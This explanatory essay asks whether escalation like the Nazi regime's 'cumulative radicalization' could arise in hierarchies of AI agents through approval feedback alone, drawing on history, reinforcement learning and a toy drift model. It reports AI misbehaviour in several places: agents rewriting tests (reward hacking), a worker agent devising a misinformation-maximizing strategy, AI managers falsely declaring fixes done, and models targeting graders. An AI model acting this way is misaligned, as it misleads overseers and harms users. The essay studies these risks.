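# Does runaway escalation need personal stakes, or is approval feedback enough?

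## Escalation without orders, and why AI subordinates raise the question

Cumulative radicalization is a term from the history of Nazi Germany for a process in which competing parts of a regime push one another into ever more extreme measures without a central plan. The German historian Hans Mommsen described it in a 1976 encyclopedia article to explain how persecution could grow harsher year after year when nobody had set its course in advance. The idea is now relevant to artificial intelligence because developers have begun to build teams in which one AI system assigns work to others and judges the results. These AI subordinates have no salaries to raise and no superiors to fear, so it is an open question whether the same process could occur among them.

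### How policy outran orders in the Nazi state

Historians of the Third Reich once split into two camps. Intentionalists held that Hitler intended from early on to kill the European Jews and then did so. Functionalists, including Mommsen, gave more weight to how party and state institutions worked and to the rivalries within them. In *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, a 1997 interview with Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, Mommsen said the dispute had lost much of its point because each side had adopted arguments from the other.

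The concept remained in use after the quarrel ended. The British historian Ian Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”*, summed it up as forces within the regime "constantly pushing each other into ever more radical measures" and becoming increasingly hard to deflect. Mommsen (2000), in *Future Challenges to Holocaust Scholarship*, called the persecution of the Jews "ever escalating, but not initially deliberately planned".

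In Mommsen's account, escalation continued partly because the regime had no institution that could stop it. Party and state had no clear division of powers, so their chiefs fought over jurisdiction. No cabinet or party council settled these disputes, and each chief cited a different order from Hitler. The regime's measures also kept creating emergencies, which became grounds for harsher measures. Mommsen (2012), in *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, noted that the habit of creating a new agency for each purpose made the regime more efficient in the short run while dissolving the government's unity and authority.

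Mommsen mostly describes pressure between rivals. Kershaw added subordinates' efforts to anticipate what the leader wanted. The title of Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) comes from a routine speech that Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, gave in February 1934. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything he hoped to achieve, so everyone had a duty to work towards the Führer "along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who guessed wrong would notice soon enough, while anyone who guessed right could one day expect "the sudden legal confirmation of his work".

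Kershaw did not number any stages, but the essay contains all the parts of a cycle:

1. A vague goal comes from above. Hitler's vision of national rebirth was, in Kershaw's words, "undefined and largely undefinable", and officials used it as a guide to action all the same.
2. A subordinate guesses what the goal requires and acts on the guess.
3. Approval follows after the fact. Unless an initiative was inopportune, it was "more or less guaranteed sanction from above".
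4. The approved act becomes normal, and the next subordinate starts from there. Kershaw describes the unthinkable turning feasible, from compulsory sterilization in 1933 to the killing of disabled patients by 1939.

The fourth step turns the cycle into an escalation loop, in which the response in each round makes a more extreme act more likely in the next, even if nobody ever says "go further". The person who gives the approval (the approver, from here on) develops a drifting standard, an idea of what is normal that moves towards whatever he or she has recently accepted. Without the fourth step, every subordinate would start from the same point, and the regime would get many zealous acts of roughly equal severity.

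Hitler still took an active part in the escalation. Kershaw describes him setting the barbaric tone "time after time", and approving is itself an act. *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship* (2009), a late essay by Mommsen, records that critics accused the functionalists of indirectly excusing the crimes by explaining them through systems.

### Four things a subordinate might gain or fear

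The people in the human version of the cycle had personal stakes, meaning things they could gain or lose beyond the task itself. Four of these stakes matter here.

An official who hopes for promotion has a reason to guess that superiors want something extreme, especially when a rival has already guessed. Fear can have the same effect, since a person afraid of looking lukewarm may do more than the goal needs, to be safe. People who profit from plunder under one measure have an interest in a wider one. A sadist can treat a vague goal as permission for cruelty, and each approval removes another restraint. Careers and enrichment figure prominently in Kershaw's essay, though he also counts people with little or no ideological motive among those who worked towards the Führer.

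An AI system does not earn a pension or keep stolen furniture. To understand what takes the place of these rewards, one needs to know roughly how developers build and train it.

### What approval does to an AI agent

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Billions of internal numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, open files and look things up, and that feeds the results back so it can take the next step. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using research on human management to study how AI teams are run, summarizes this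 as "A model plus a harness makes an agent".

Developers first train a model to predict huge quantities of existing text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, which changes the weights by trial and scoring. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and a training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. In one common version the adjustment depends on the attempt's score minus the average score of its group:

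adjustment ∝ score − average score

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug and two of the fixes work. A working fix scores 1 and a failed one 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program then makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. Over thousands of tasks, these small adjustments change what the model tends to do. They can only act on behavior the model already produces occasionally, because an attempt has to occur before it can be scored.

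Engineers call the score a "reward", which can mislead because the model does not receive anything. The score is a number in the rule used to update the model, and it usually never appears in the model's input. After the update, only the change in the model's tendencies remains.

A computer can score a bug fix by running tests, but there is no such test for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the score. Some use an AI judge instead. In either case, the score measures what an approver liked, which may not be what was good.

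Approval can also influence a model's behavior without training. A model's context is all the text it is working from at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened, and the messages so far. If that context includes a manager's note calling a bold draft "exactly what we need", the next draft will tend to resemble the bold one. The model's weights don't change, so the effect ends with the conversation unless someone copies the note or the draft to a place where later agents will read it. Training is slower, but its effects last and reach every copy of the model.

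Approval feedback is any signal that an approver accepted, praised or highly scored a piece of work, whether the signal changes a model in training or only enters the model's current context. Two known faults of AI systems show how such feedback can go wrong.

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a programming agent scored on passing tests might rewrite the tests. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists susceptibility to reward hacking as one way agents differ from people. That contrast seems overdrawn, since employees game their targets too, but nobody disputes that agents do it.

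Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to say what pleases its audience at the expense of what is true or right. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. In the cycle, a sycophantic worker could offer what the manager seems likely to approve, and a sycophantic manager could accept the worker's own account of how well things went. Neither fault is escalation by itself, because the flattery could stay at the same level indefinitely.

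### AI managers over AI workers

An AI manager is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and handles their results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a large example at Anthropic, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The engineers told the lead to split up the problem, and the helpers to take their work from the lead and ask it about anything they did not understand. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic messages stating how much time was left and urging it to carry on. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database.

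This case resembles parts of the four-step cycle, since helpers act on a superior's instructions and a shared record lets one agent start from what another has left behind. But the final approver was a grader that checked proofs written in the formal language Lean. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, and every submission must meet the same standard. Such a check is an anchor, meaning anything that pulls an approver's standard back to a fixed point. Mathematics has unusually many anchors, while a team that ranks news stories or plans a sales campaign may have only the manager's opinion to go by.

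That opinion can be poor. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a programming system that copies the human arrangement of managers who plan and review and workers who execute. Its designers found that managers with access to the files tended to declare that the fix was already in place instead of analyzing the problem, so they limited the managers to text. This shows an AI superior giving unwarranted approval, though the mistake was not an extreme one.

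AI workers may also have to guess, though for a more mundane reason than the vagueness of a Führer's vision. In the experimental design of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a principal agent receives a task and may refuse it, pass it on unchanged or pass on an altered version, perhaps without sensitive context. The subordinate agent sees only the instruction it is given, not the original task or the principal's reasoning, so it must infer the purpose.

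A worker also does not always wait for instructions. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports a run in which a team of agents was building a news recommendation system. The agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy on its own that maximized misinformation, then sought approval from the agent in charge of the ranking engine. This exchange between two machines was a guess followed by a request for approval, but it lasted only one round, which leaves open whether a second would have gone further.

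### Escalation and spread

Escalation means that each step is more extreme than the last, while spread means that more agents do the same thing. Suppose one agent in a software team marks a failing test as passed. If forty others do the same, the habit has spread but not escalated. If a second agent deletes the test, and a third sees the deletion accepted and forges the log that would have revealed it, the team has escalated with only three agents.

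Spread and escalation are easy to confuse because total harm rises in both. A round-by-round rise in the share of agents that cheat shows only spread. To find escalation, a researcher needs a severity scale fixed beforehand and a series of rounds, each starting from what the approver accepted in the previous one. A single act on the first attempt is not escalation, however bad it is. Spread may well contribute to escalation, since a practice that everyone follows is a likely candidate for the new normal, but that link needs separate evidence.

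Lattimer and colleagues point out that AI agents often go wrong in identical ways when they run on one model or on close relatives of it. If forty such agents all mark failing tests as passed, they may have picked up the habit from one another, or each may have arrived at it alone. Only a comparison with agents that worked in isolation can show which happened.

### The two positions

The optimistic view is that personal stakes drove escalation in the human cases. An AI subordinate has no career to advance, nothing to fear, no use for plunder and no taste for cruelty, so a vague goal and a pleased manager would give it no reason to outdo the agent before it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) doesn't argue for this view but offers a premise for it, that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions.

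The opposing position is that approval drove the escalation, and that careers and fear only made people respond to it. An agent that tends to produce whatever last won approval could keep escalating, with no motive of its own, if the approver's standard drifts. Anthropic has raised a more general worry that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wanted.

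## The arguments, and a simple model of the loop

The optimistic view rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Personal stakes fueled escalation in the human cases.
2. AI subordinates have no personal stakes.
3. So the fuel is missing, and a hierarchy of AI agents will not escalate as the Nazi state did.

This chain has a gap even if its facts are correct. "Fueled" could mean that stakes helped the process along or that the process could not have run without them, and only the second meaning supports the conclusion. If careers merely sped up the escalation, an organization without careers would still escalate, but more slowly.

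### Who holds something like the optimistic argument

Several writers defend parts of this argument, though none puts it in exactly this form. The closest is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can also build it without fear, anger or frustration. He cited a 2006 US military survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. Arkin also listed motives for killing civilians, including revenge, lust for power and looting, and called such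 thinking "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts".

But some entries in Arkin's lists don't depend on emotion. His explanations for war crimes include unclear orders and outside pressure to produce a high body count. A body count is a score, and a machine trained to raise it would not need anger to do so. The motives he lists for killing civilians include utility, meaning that the killing helps to win the war, and an agent could decide to kill for that reason through planning alone. Arkin's robots would also carry a machine-readable version of the laws of war as an anchor, and a good enough anchor might restrain even an agent that had motives.

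Other optimists addressed a different fear, that AI will seize power for itself. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not have to evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, traces despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he suggests that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoo, a comic-strip creature so generous that it barbecues itself for people to eat.

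The shmoo is an awkward example for the optimist, because it wants nothing for itself and still goes to a lethal extreme to satisfy somebody else. The Scientific American essay ends by saying that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". That rules out a takeover, which requires disobedience, but not escalation by guesswork, in which subordinates obey too well and overdo what they take the command to mean.

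The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a more careful argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, replying to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that competition between developers amounts to natural selection and will favor selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that developers decide which systems to copy and release, so the process looks more like the domestication of animals. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and killed or stopped breeding the ones that attacked humans. They used the same method to breed vicious fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich write that in domestication "everything depends on the desires of the breeders", so a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

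In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry added that developers select for obedience and, in ChatGPT and similar models, "even obsequiousness". He meant this as evidence that AI systems are not becoming selfish, but he was also describing sycophancy.

### The reply: behavior can ratchet without a motive

The opposing argument starts from the fact that training works the same way whether or not the model cares about its score. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner was arguing against the assumption that trained systems will come to value reward for its own sake. Optimists can welcome that point, but it also weakens their case, because training can reinforce patterns of thinking even in an agent that craves nothing.

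A small example shows how a ratchet could work. Suppose an AI worker writes eight sales emails, four about as pushy as the last one its manager accepted and four slightly pushier. The manager scores the tamer emails 0.4 and the pushier ones 0.6, so the average is 0.5. The training program weights each email by its distance from the average, which is 0.1 for all eight, and makes the pushier kind more likely and the tamer kind less likely. After many repetitions the worker writes only the pushier kind. All eight emails then get the same score, so none differs from the average and the training has no further effect.

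If the manager's standard stays where it was, the worker stops getting pushier. But suppose the manager now treats the pushier emails as ordinary, scoring them 0.4, and gives 0.6 to the occasional email that goes further still. The gap between scores has reopened, so the next updates make the worker pushier again, without the worker wanting to be pushy or wanting anything at all.

Something similar can happen without training if emails the manager accepted stay in the worker's context as examples. But a worker that only copies the last accepted email will keep producing the same email. If its drafts vary at random, half bolder and half milder, and the manager picks among them without regard to boldness, the accepted emails' boldness will drift up and down without rising steadily. It will rise steadily only if bolder drafts earn more approval than drafts that match the last accepted email.

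That extra approval could come from several places. A manager that judges emails by how many customers reply may find that pushy ones do better, at least for a while. A vague goal can also produce it, as national rebirth did for the officials in Kershaw's essay, because acts that pursue the goal harder look better. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that competition between companies can lead to outcomes none of the companies intended.

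The reply is also limited, because many scorers do not drift. A preference model that developers train once and then leave alone will give the same email the same score on the last day as on the first. A worker may learn to exploit the model's flaws, which is reward hacking, but the worker stops changing once its score can rise no further. So the danger comes mainly from approvers whose context fills with work they have accepted, and from those that developers retrain on such work.

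### Whether approval is itself a stake

An optimist might object that this reply assumes a motive without saying so, because a high score motivates a trained model in the same way that promotion motivates a clerk.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the training produced. It may have produced only a habit of writing pushy emails, because pushy emails used to score well. The model has nothing to gain or lose by the habit, so it is hard to call it a stake. But training may instead have produced a model that works out what its grader wants and then does it. Approval would be a stake for such a model, as promotion was for the official, even in situations that no one had trained it for.

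If both models were told that the manager had started to reward restraint, the approval-seeker would tone down its next email, whereas the other model's habit might persist until further training removed it. That makes the approval-seeker easier to correct, provided that somebody changes what the manager approves.

There is some evidence that current models seek approval in this stronger sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two models from OpenAI's o3 line, using tests designed to bring out such behavior. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The same paper reports that Anthropic, using a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, found signs of unspoken grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention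 grading.

An assistant can be aware of a grader without trying to please them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures the two separately. Its test requests open with a user who claims to be one of the assistant's graders. An AI judge then reads the assistant's private reasoning and records whether it mentions the grader and whether it treats the grader's wishes as a reason to answer. If the assistant notices the claim but ignores it, it has shown awareness but no stake.

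Even a real desire for approval might take different forms. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), distinguishes a model that pursues the score on its current task from one that wants developers to keep deploying it, even if that means a lower score today. The second has a stake in its own future. The first has no reason to prepare for a more extreme step tomorrow, though it would take that step today if it scored best. Mallen presents these as idealized types and thinks it far from certain that they will arise. His later article, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes the misalignment of present models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to these types.

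The optimistic argument has a problem whether or not approval has become a stake for AI subordinates. If it has, they do have stakes, and if it hasn't, a mere habit can still ratchet up their behavior. The optimist could count every tendency to repeat approved behavior as a stake, which would make escalation require stakes by definition. But then any AI system trained on approval would have stakes, and the claim that escalation requires them would no longer be reassuring.

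### The brakes that go missing with the stakes

People also have personal reasons not to escalate further. An official may fear prosecution if the regime falls. A soldier may feel sick at what he is doing, or desert. If AI agents lack personal stakes, they lack these reasons too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework for when an AI system would find it worthwhile to seize power helps sort out these arguments. In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he illustrates it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, her inhibition is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take, and her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid outcomes such as getting caught. The essay is about agents that go rogue, but the same terms fit agents that go too far in obeying. Hope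 of promotion is a form of ambition, disgust is an inhibition, and fear of being put on trial is failure aversion. The optimistic argument takes away the ambition but not the inhibition and failure aversion, which should be taken away too.

Arkin's own evidence includes an example of inhibition. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Arkin uses the figure to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. Historians have since questioned how S. L. A. Marshall, who published it, arrived at it. But if it is even roughly right, reluctance once greatly limited killing, and a weapon would have that reluctance only if someone deliberately built it in.

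Other writers worry most about losing such brakes. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, whistleblowers expose companies, and even autocrats need the support of groups such as the army. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, in which the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A government staffed by AI systems loyal to one leader would have no such people.

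Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI officials, if humans succeed in controlling them, would not take part in corruption, build power bases of their own, or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Less corruption would weaken one driver of escalation, but officials without convictions would also have one less reason to refuse orders.

Developers can add artificial brakes, chiefly rules and trained refusals. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure on developers to make government and military AI systems follow the law. They also warn that laws, instructions and moral norms often conflict, and that an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an act is legal, or may have false information from the people using it. A worker that receives only a small part of a plan, as in the delegation experiments described earlier, may see no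 reason to refuse.

Refusal would also work differently in a workforce of copies. In an army, one man in fifty may desert while the others stay. Copies of one AI model tend to refuse the same requests, which could make an AI workforce more dependable than any army. But if a request is worded so that it gets past one copy, it will probably get past the rest too, leaving none to report it.

### Approval as a cure

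Approval can also prevent escalation. If the manager in the email example marks down every message that is pushier than company policy allows, training makes such messages rarer. Breeders produced gentle dogs this way, through the same mechanism that drives the ratchet.

Redwood Research describes a more technical version, called myopic oversight with non-myopic approval. In reinforcement learning, a training program can credit each action with its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less:

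return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An overseer can add a term to each action's return, based on where they think the action will lead. They can then immediately reduce the credit for a step that would raise the final score but make something worse possible. Mallen is interested in the method for a different reason. He wants agents that care about nothing beyond a single action, which leaves them little room to plot. But the method also shows that approval can reflect more than the immediate result if the approver looks ahead.

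Knowledge alone does not make an approver safe. Breeders of fighting dogs knew what they were selecting for. An approver has to see the excess and object to it, and keep objecting after the fiftieth example. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI labor to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. A person may then see only an AI manager's summary, in which case the AI manager gives the approval that shapes the AI workers.

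### A model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows how these forces could combine. The model below is an illustration, not a finding, and its numbers are invented. It uses four quantities:

- u is how far the approver's standard has moved from where it started.
- d is how far each proposal goes beyond the current standard.
- h is how much the approver gets used to what it sees, as a share of d.
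- k is the pull of the anchor, as the share of the drift that it removes in each round.

The standard in the next round is then:

next u = (1 − k)(u + h·d)

With d = 1, h = 0.5, k = 0.1 and a standard that starts at zero, the first proposal lies 1 unit beyond the norm. The approver gets used to half of that, which moves the standard to 0.5, and the anchor removes a tenth, leaving 0.45. The second proposal lies 1 unit beyond the new standard, at 1.45. The standard moves to 0.95, and the anchor brings it back to 0.855.

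The drift slows each round because the anchor removes a share of a growing total, while habituation adds the same amount every time. The two balance at u = (1 − k)·h·d / k. With k = 0.1 the standard levels off at 4.5, and with k = 0.5 at 0.5. With no anchor, the standard rises without limit by half a unit per round, reaching 10 after 20 rounds.

Proposals might also get bolder as the standard moves. Each acceptance could suggest to the worker that the manager wants more of the same, for instance. Let d = 1 + 0.4u, and keep h at 0.5. The equation becomes:

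next u = (1 − k)(1.2u + 0.5)

Each round now multiplies the existing drift by 1.2(1 − k) before adding anything new. When k is below one sixth, that factor is above 1, so the drift compounds and its growth becomes runaway.

| Anchor (k) | d = 1: after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit | d = 1 + 0.4u: after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none | 13.0 | 93.3 | none |
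| 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 20.6 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With an anchor of k = 0.1, the standard levels off at 4.5 if proposals are steady, but it keeps rising if proposals grow. The two cases look similar in the first few rounds. After five rounds, the standard is 1.8 with steady proposals and 2.6 with growing ones. Someone who watched only those rounds could easily mistake a runaway for a process that was about to settle down.

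In this equation, a subordinate's ambition matters only because it raises d, and fear of punishment for excess lowers d. Neither is necessary for runaway, because a trained habit of overshooting is enough to make d positive. With steady proposals and no anchor, even a very timid subordinate with d = 0.1 moves the standard by 1 unit in 20 rounds and by 10 units in 200.

Fear can still affect the outcome. If it halves every proposal in the growing case, so that d = 0.5 + 0.2u, the threshold for runaway drops from one sixth to one eleventh. An anchor of 0.1 is then just strong enough to stop the growth, though only at 22.5.

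Disgust and desertion probably work differently from a constant fear, since they get stronger as the acts get worse. To represent that, let d = 1 − 0.2u, so that proposals exceed the standard by less as it moves, and stop exceeding it at u = 5. The standard then approaches 5 and goes no further, even with no anchor, because the subordinates' own reluctance stops the escalation. If they are replaced with agents that have no such reluctance, d goes back to 1 and the limit disappears. Removing personal stakes could therefore make escalation worse, as the lost-brakes argument claims.

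The approver's stakes instead affect k. A manager who expects to answer in court for what he approves has a reason to keep going back to the written rules, which raises k.

An anchor also has to act often enough. Suppose an AI manager approves everything, and a human reviewer cuts the accumulated drift in half every tenth round. With d = 1, the standard eventually swings between about 5 and 10, whereas the same review every round would hold it at 0.5. With d = 1 + 0.4u, the existing drift multiplies about sixfold over ten rounds, so it keeps growing despite the reviews.

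All of these results assume that proposals overshoot and that the standard drifts. If either d or h is zero, u stays at zero, regardless of what anyone wants or fears. An optimist can therefore accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumptions. An agent with no motives might propose exactly what the manager accepted last time, which would make d zero. Engineers might start a fresh copy of the manager for every decision, with the same instructions and no memory of earlier decisions, which would make h zero.

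The model also assumes a single scale of severity and a single approver who accepts every proposal. A real approver would reject some, especially those far beyond what it was used to. A figure such as 93.3 should not be taken literally, because someone would notice, or the organization would run out of money or things to do. But researchers could measure d and h in a real system by comparing each proposal with the last accepted one, and by asking a manager to judge the same test case before and after it had approved a series of others.

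### Runaway selection in biology

Biologists have long known of a similar loop, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Suppose some females prefer males with longer tails. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the long tail and the preference, so the two become linked. When long-tailed males leave more descendants, they spread the preference as well as the tail. More females then prefer long tails, which gives males with even longer tails a greater advantage.

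Fisher concluded that such a process would speed up in proportion to how far it had already gone, much as it does in the model when proposals grow with the standard. It ends when the tail lowers the males' chance of survival enough to cancel out their success in mating. The birds don't intend any of this, and human breeders can also change a breed without planning to. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin called this "unconscious selection", in which people alter a breed simply by favoring certain animals.

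The comparison with AI is loose in one respect. In Fisher's account, preference and trait grow together because offspring inherit both, whereas an AI manager's standard would more often drift because of what the manager had seen. The closest parallel would be if developers trained the manager and the workers on the same pool of accepted work, so that each round made the proposals bolder and the manager more tolerant. Unlike Fisher's birds, developers can keep an untouched copy of the original manager and check whether it would still approve what the current one accepts.

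## What the historical record shows about motives

If personal stakes drove escalation in the human cases, escalation should have gone further where people had more to gain or fear. This test is rough because ambition and fear did not vary randomly among officials, but historians and economists have studied several cases closely enough to try it. The results differ depending on the type of stake.

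### Many motives, one direction

In the speech that gave Kershaw his title, Willikens called later legal confirmation the "finest reward" and did not mention money or rank. He offered approval, but this approval also had a practical use, because an official who had acted outside the law would be safer once his actions were made legal.

Kershaw's clearest example of a race for approval comes from the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939. Hitler told his regional chiefs there that he asked only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau competed to get there first, and this became a contest in brutality, which Hitler allegedly wanted to avoid.

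The two men used different methods, however. Greiser kept Poles and Germans strictly apart. Forster's province had seen some of the worst mass shootings of 1939, but his officials later registered large numbers of Poles as Germans after little or no examination, which infuriated Greiser. This was reward hacking, since it improved the result Hitler had asked for by changing the labels. So a vague goal and a rival sometimes lead to false records rather than harsher acts.

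In 1942, Greiser treated permission to kill one group as permission to kill another. By May he had recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, the killing of 100,000 Jews in the Warthegau. That month he also proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the secret would get out, that the Polish population might become restless and that foreign propagandists would use it. These officials wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser answered that he saw no need to ask again, because Hitler had told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgment.

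Greiser already ruled the province, so it is hard to say what he stood to gain. After the war, one of his administrators testified that Greiser never missed an opportunity to mention in speeches how highly the Führer favored him. Hitler's favor may have been a large part of what he wanted.

Lower down, motives varied widely. Kershaw's list of people who worked towards the Führer includes careerists in the party and the state, small businessmen who cast doubt on a competitor's "aryan" ancestry, and citizens who settled scores with their neighbors by denouncing them to the Gestapo. Doctors rushed to nominate asylum patients for killing, in the name of a healthier people. Industrialists wanted booty and slave labor, and generals who were not Nazis wanted a modern army. Some old-fashioned conservatives found the Nazis distasteful but feared the Bolsheviks more.

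The variety of motives counts against any theory that relies on a single stake, because the doctors and the industrialists would still have taken part even if the denouncers had held no grudges.

### Fear of superiors

Stalin's subordinates had much more to fear than Hitler's. Stalin purged the people closest to him, while Hitler was reluctant to drop even discredited old comrades. Yet Kershaw sees Nazi Germany as the clearer case of runaway escalation. He finds no "inexorable" cumulative radicalization in the Soviet Union, where the regime retreated from radical policies by the mid-1930s and was able to settle down after Stalin's death. This suggests that fear was not the main driver of escalation.

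He attributes the difference to the kind of leadership. Stalin ran the party machine himself, issued a stream of directives and used barbarous methods to pursue limited aims, such as rapid industrialization. Hitler stood for a mission with no end point, and his personal authority dissolved the institutions that might have restrained it. A subordinate who met a factory target had no further to go, but nobody could say when national rebirth was complete.

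Kershaw's contrast fits the terror of 1937–38 less well, and he called his own grasp of the research on Stalinism imperfect. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites work on local Soviet officials who escalated the terror by competing for larger quotas of people to repress, because they feared for their own lives. But Stalin could stop this competition as well as start it, and Moscow ended the mass operations by decree in November 1938, after about sixteen months.

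He and Wu's own subject is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to raise China's farm and industrial output quickly. Local officials competed to report absurdly large harvests. Mao applauded, and the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, ran hundreds of articles celebrating the records. The state then set each area's grain deliveries by its reported harvest, so officials who had exaggerated had to take more grain from farmers. Between 1957 and 1959, the amount of grain the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%. About 30 million people died in the famine.

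This escalation loop centered on approval, and He and Wu tested whether fear made it worse. In 1957 and 1958 the party had branded nearly half a million people, many of them local officials, as "rightists" and sent them to labor camps and collective farms. County histories give the number of victims for 1,389 counties. He and Wu compared changes during the Leap in counties with many victims and counties with few. They counted a county as over-extracted if the state left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, roughly the subsistence level.

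A county with 226 victims rather than 55 was 11 percentage points more likely to fall below that line. Its death rate in a famine year was about 8% higher, at 28 per thousand instead of 26. Heavily and lightly purged counties had not been diverging before the purge. He and Wu did not find that the purge had led to more turnover among county party secretaries, so the purge probably worked by frightening the officials who survived it rather than by replacing them with fanatics.

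But the effect is small compared with the disaster. In normal years the death rate was 10 to 13 per thousand, so most of the rise to 28 would have happened even with the lighter purge. Fear may have had a larger effect than these figures suggest, because everybody in China knew about the purge, and a comparison between counties can't measure the effect of a fear they all shared.

At the other extreme, some killers had little to fear from refusing. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimated that 10–20% of the men assigned to the firing squads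 got out of the shooting that day, some by asking and some by slipping away.

Trapp protected the men who had stepped out. Browning added that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant had documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. The battalion nevertheless shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning, who drew partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, attributed much of the men's behavior to concern about what their comrades thought of them. A man who stepped out left the killing to the others and looked weak in front of them. Habit also mattered. Many of the men were distraught after Józefów, but later killings upset them less, and some began to volunteer. They came to see killing as more normal even though they were under very little threat.

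### Cruelty and conviction

Some of the policemen enjoyed the killing, but Browning did not think enjoyment explained the battalion's behavior. He described a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who shot when assigned to it but did not look for opportunities, and a minority of under 20% who refused or evaded. Sadism does not easily explain the second group, whose members kept killing without any apparent taste for it.

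The SS did not officially treat cruelty as a merit. In 1943 one of its courts sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years in prison after he had killed Jews on his own initiative. The judges objected to the vicious way he and his men had done it, and to the photographs he had taken and shown around. They stated that they were not punishing him for killing Jews as such.

Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogation records as Browning, but argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that Browning had believed too much of what suspects told prosecutors about their reluctance. In his view, the men killed because they shared an "eliminationist" antisemitism and thought the Jews deserved to die. That would explain why so few accepted Trapp's offer, and why the men humiliated and tormented people they could simply have shot.

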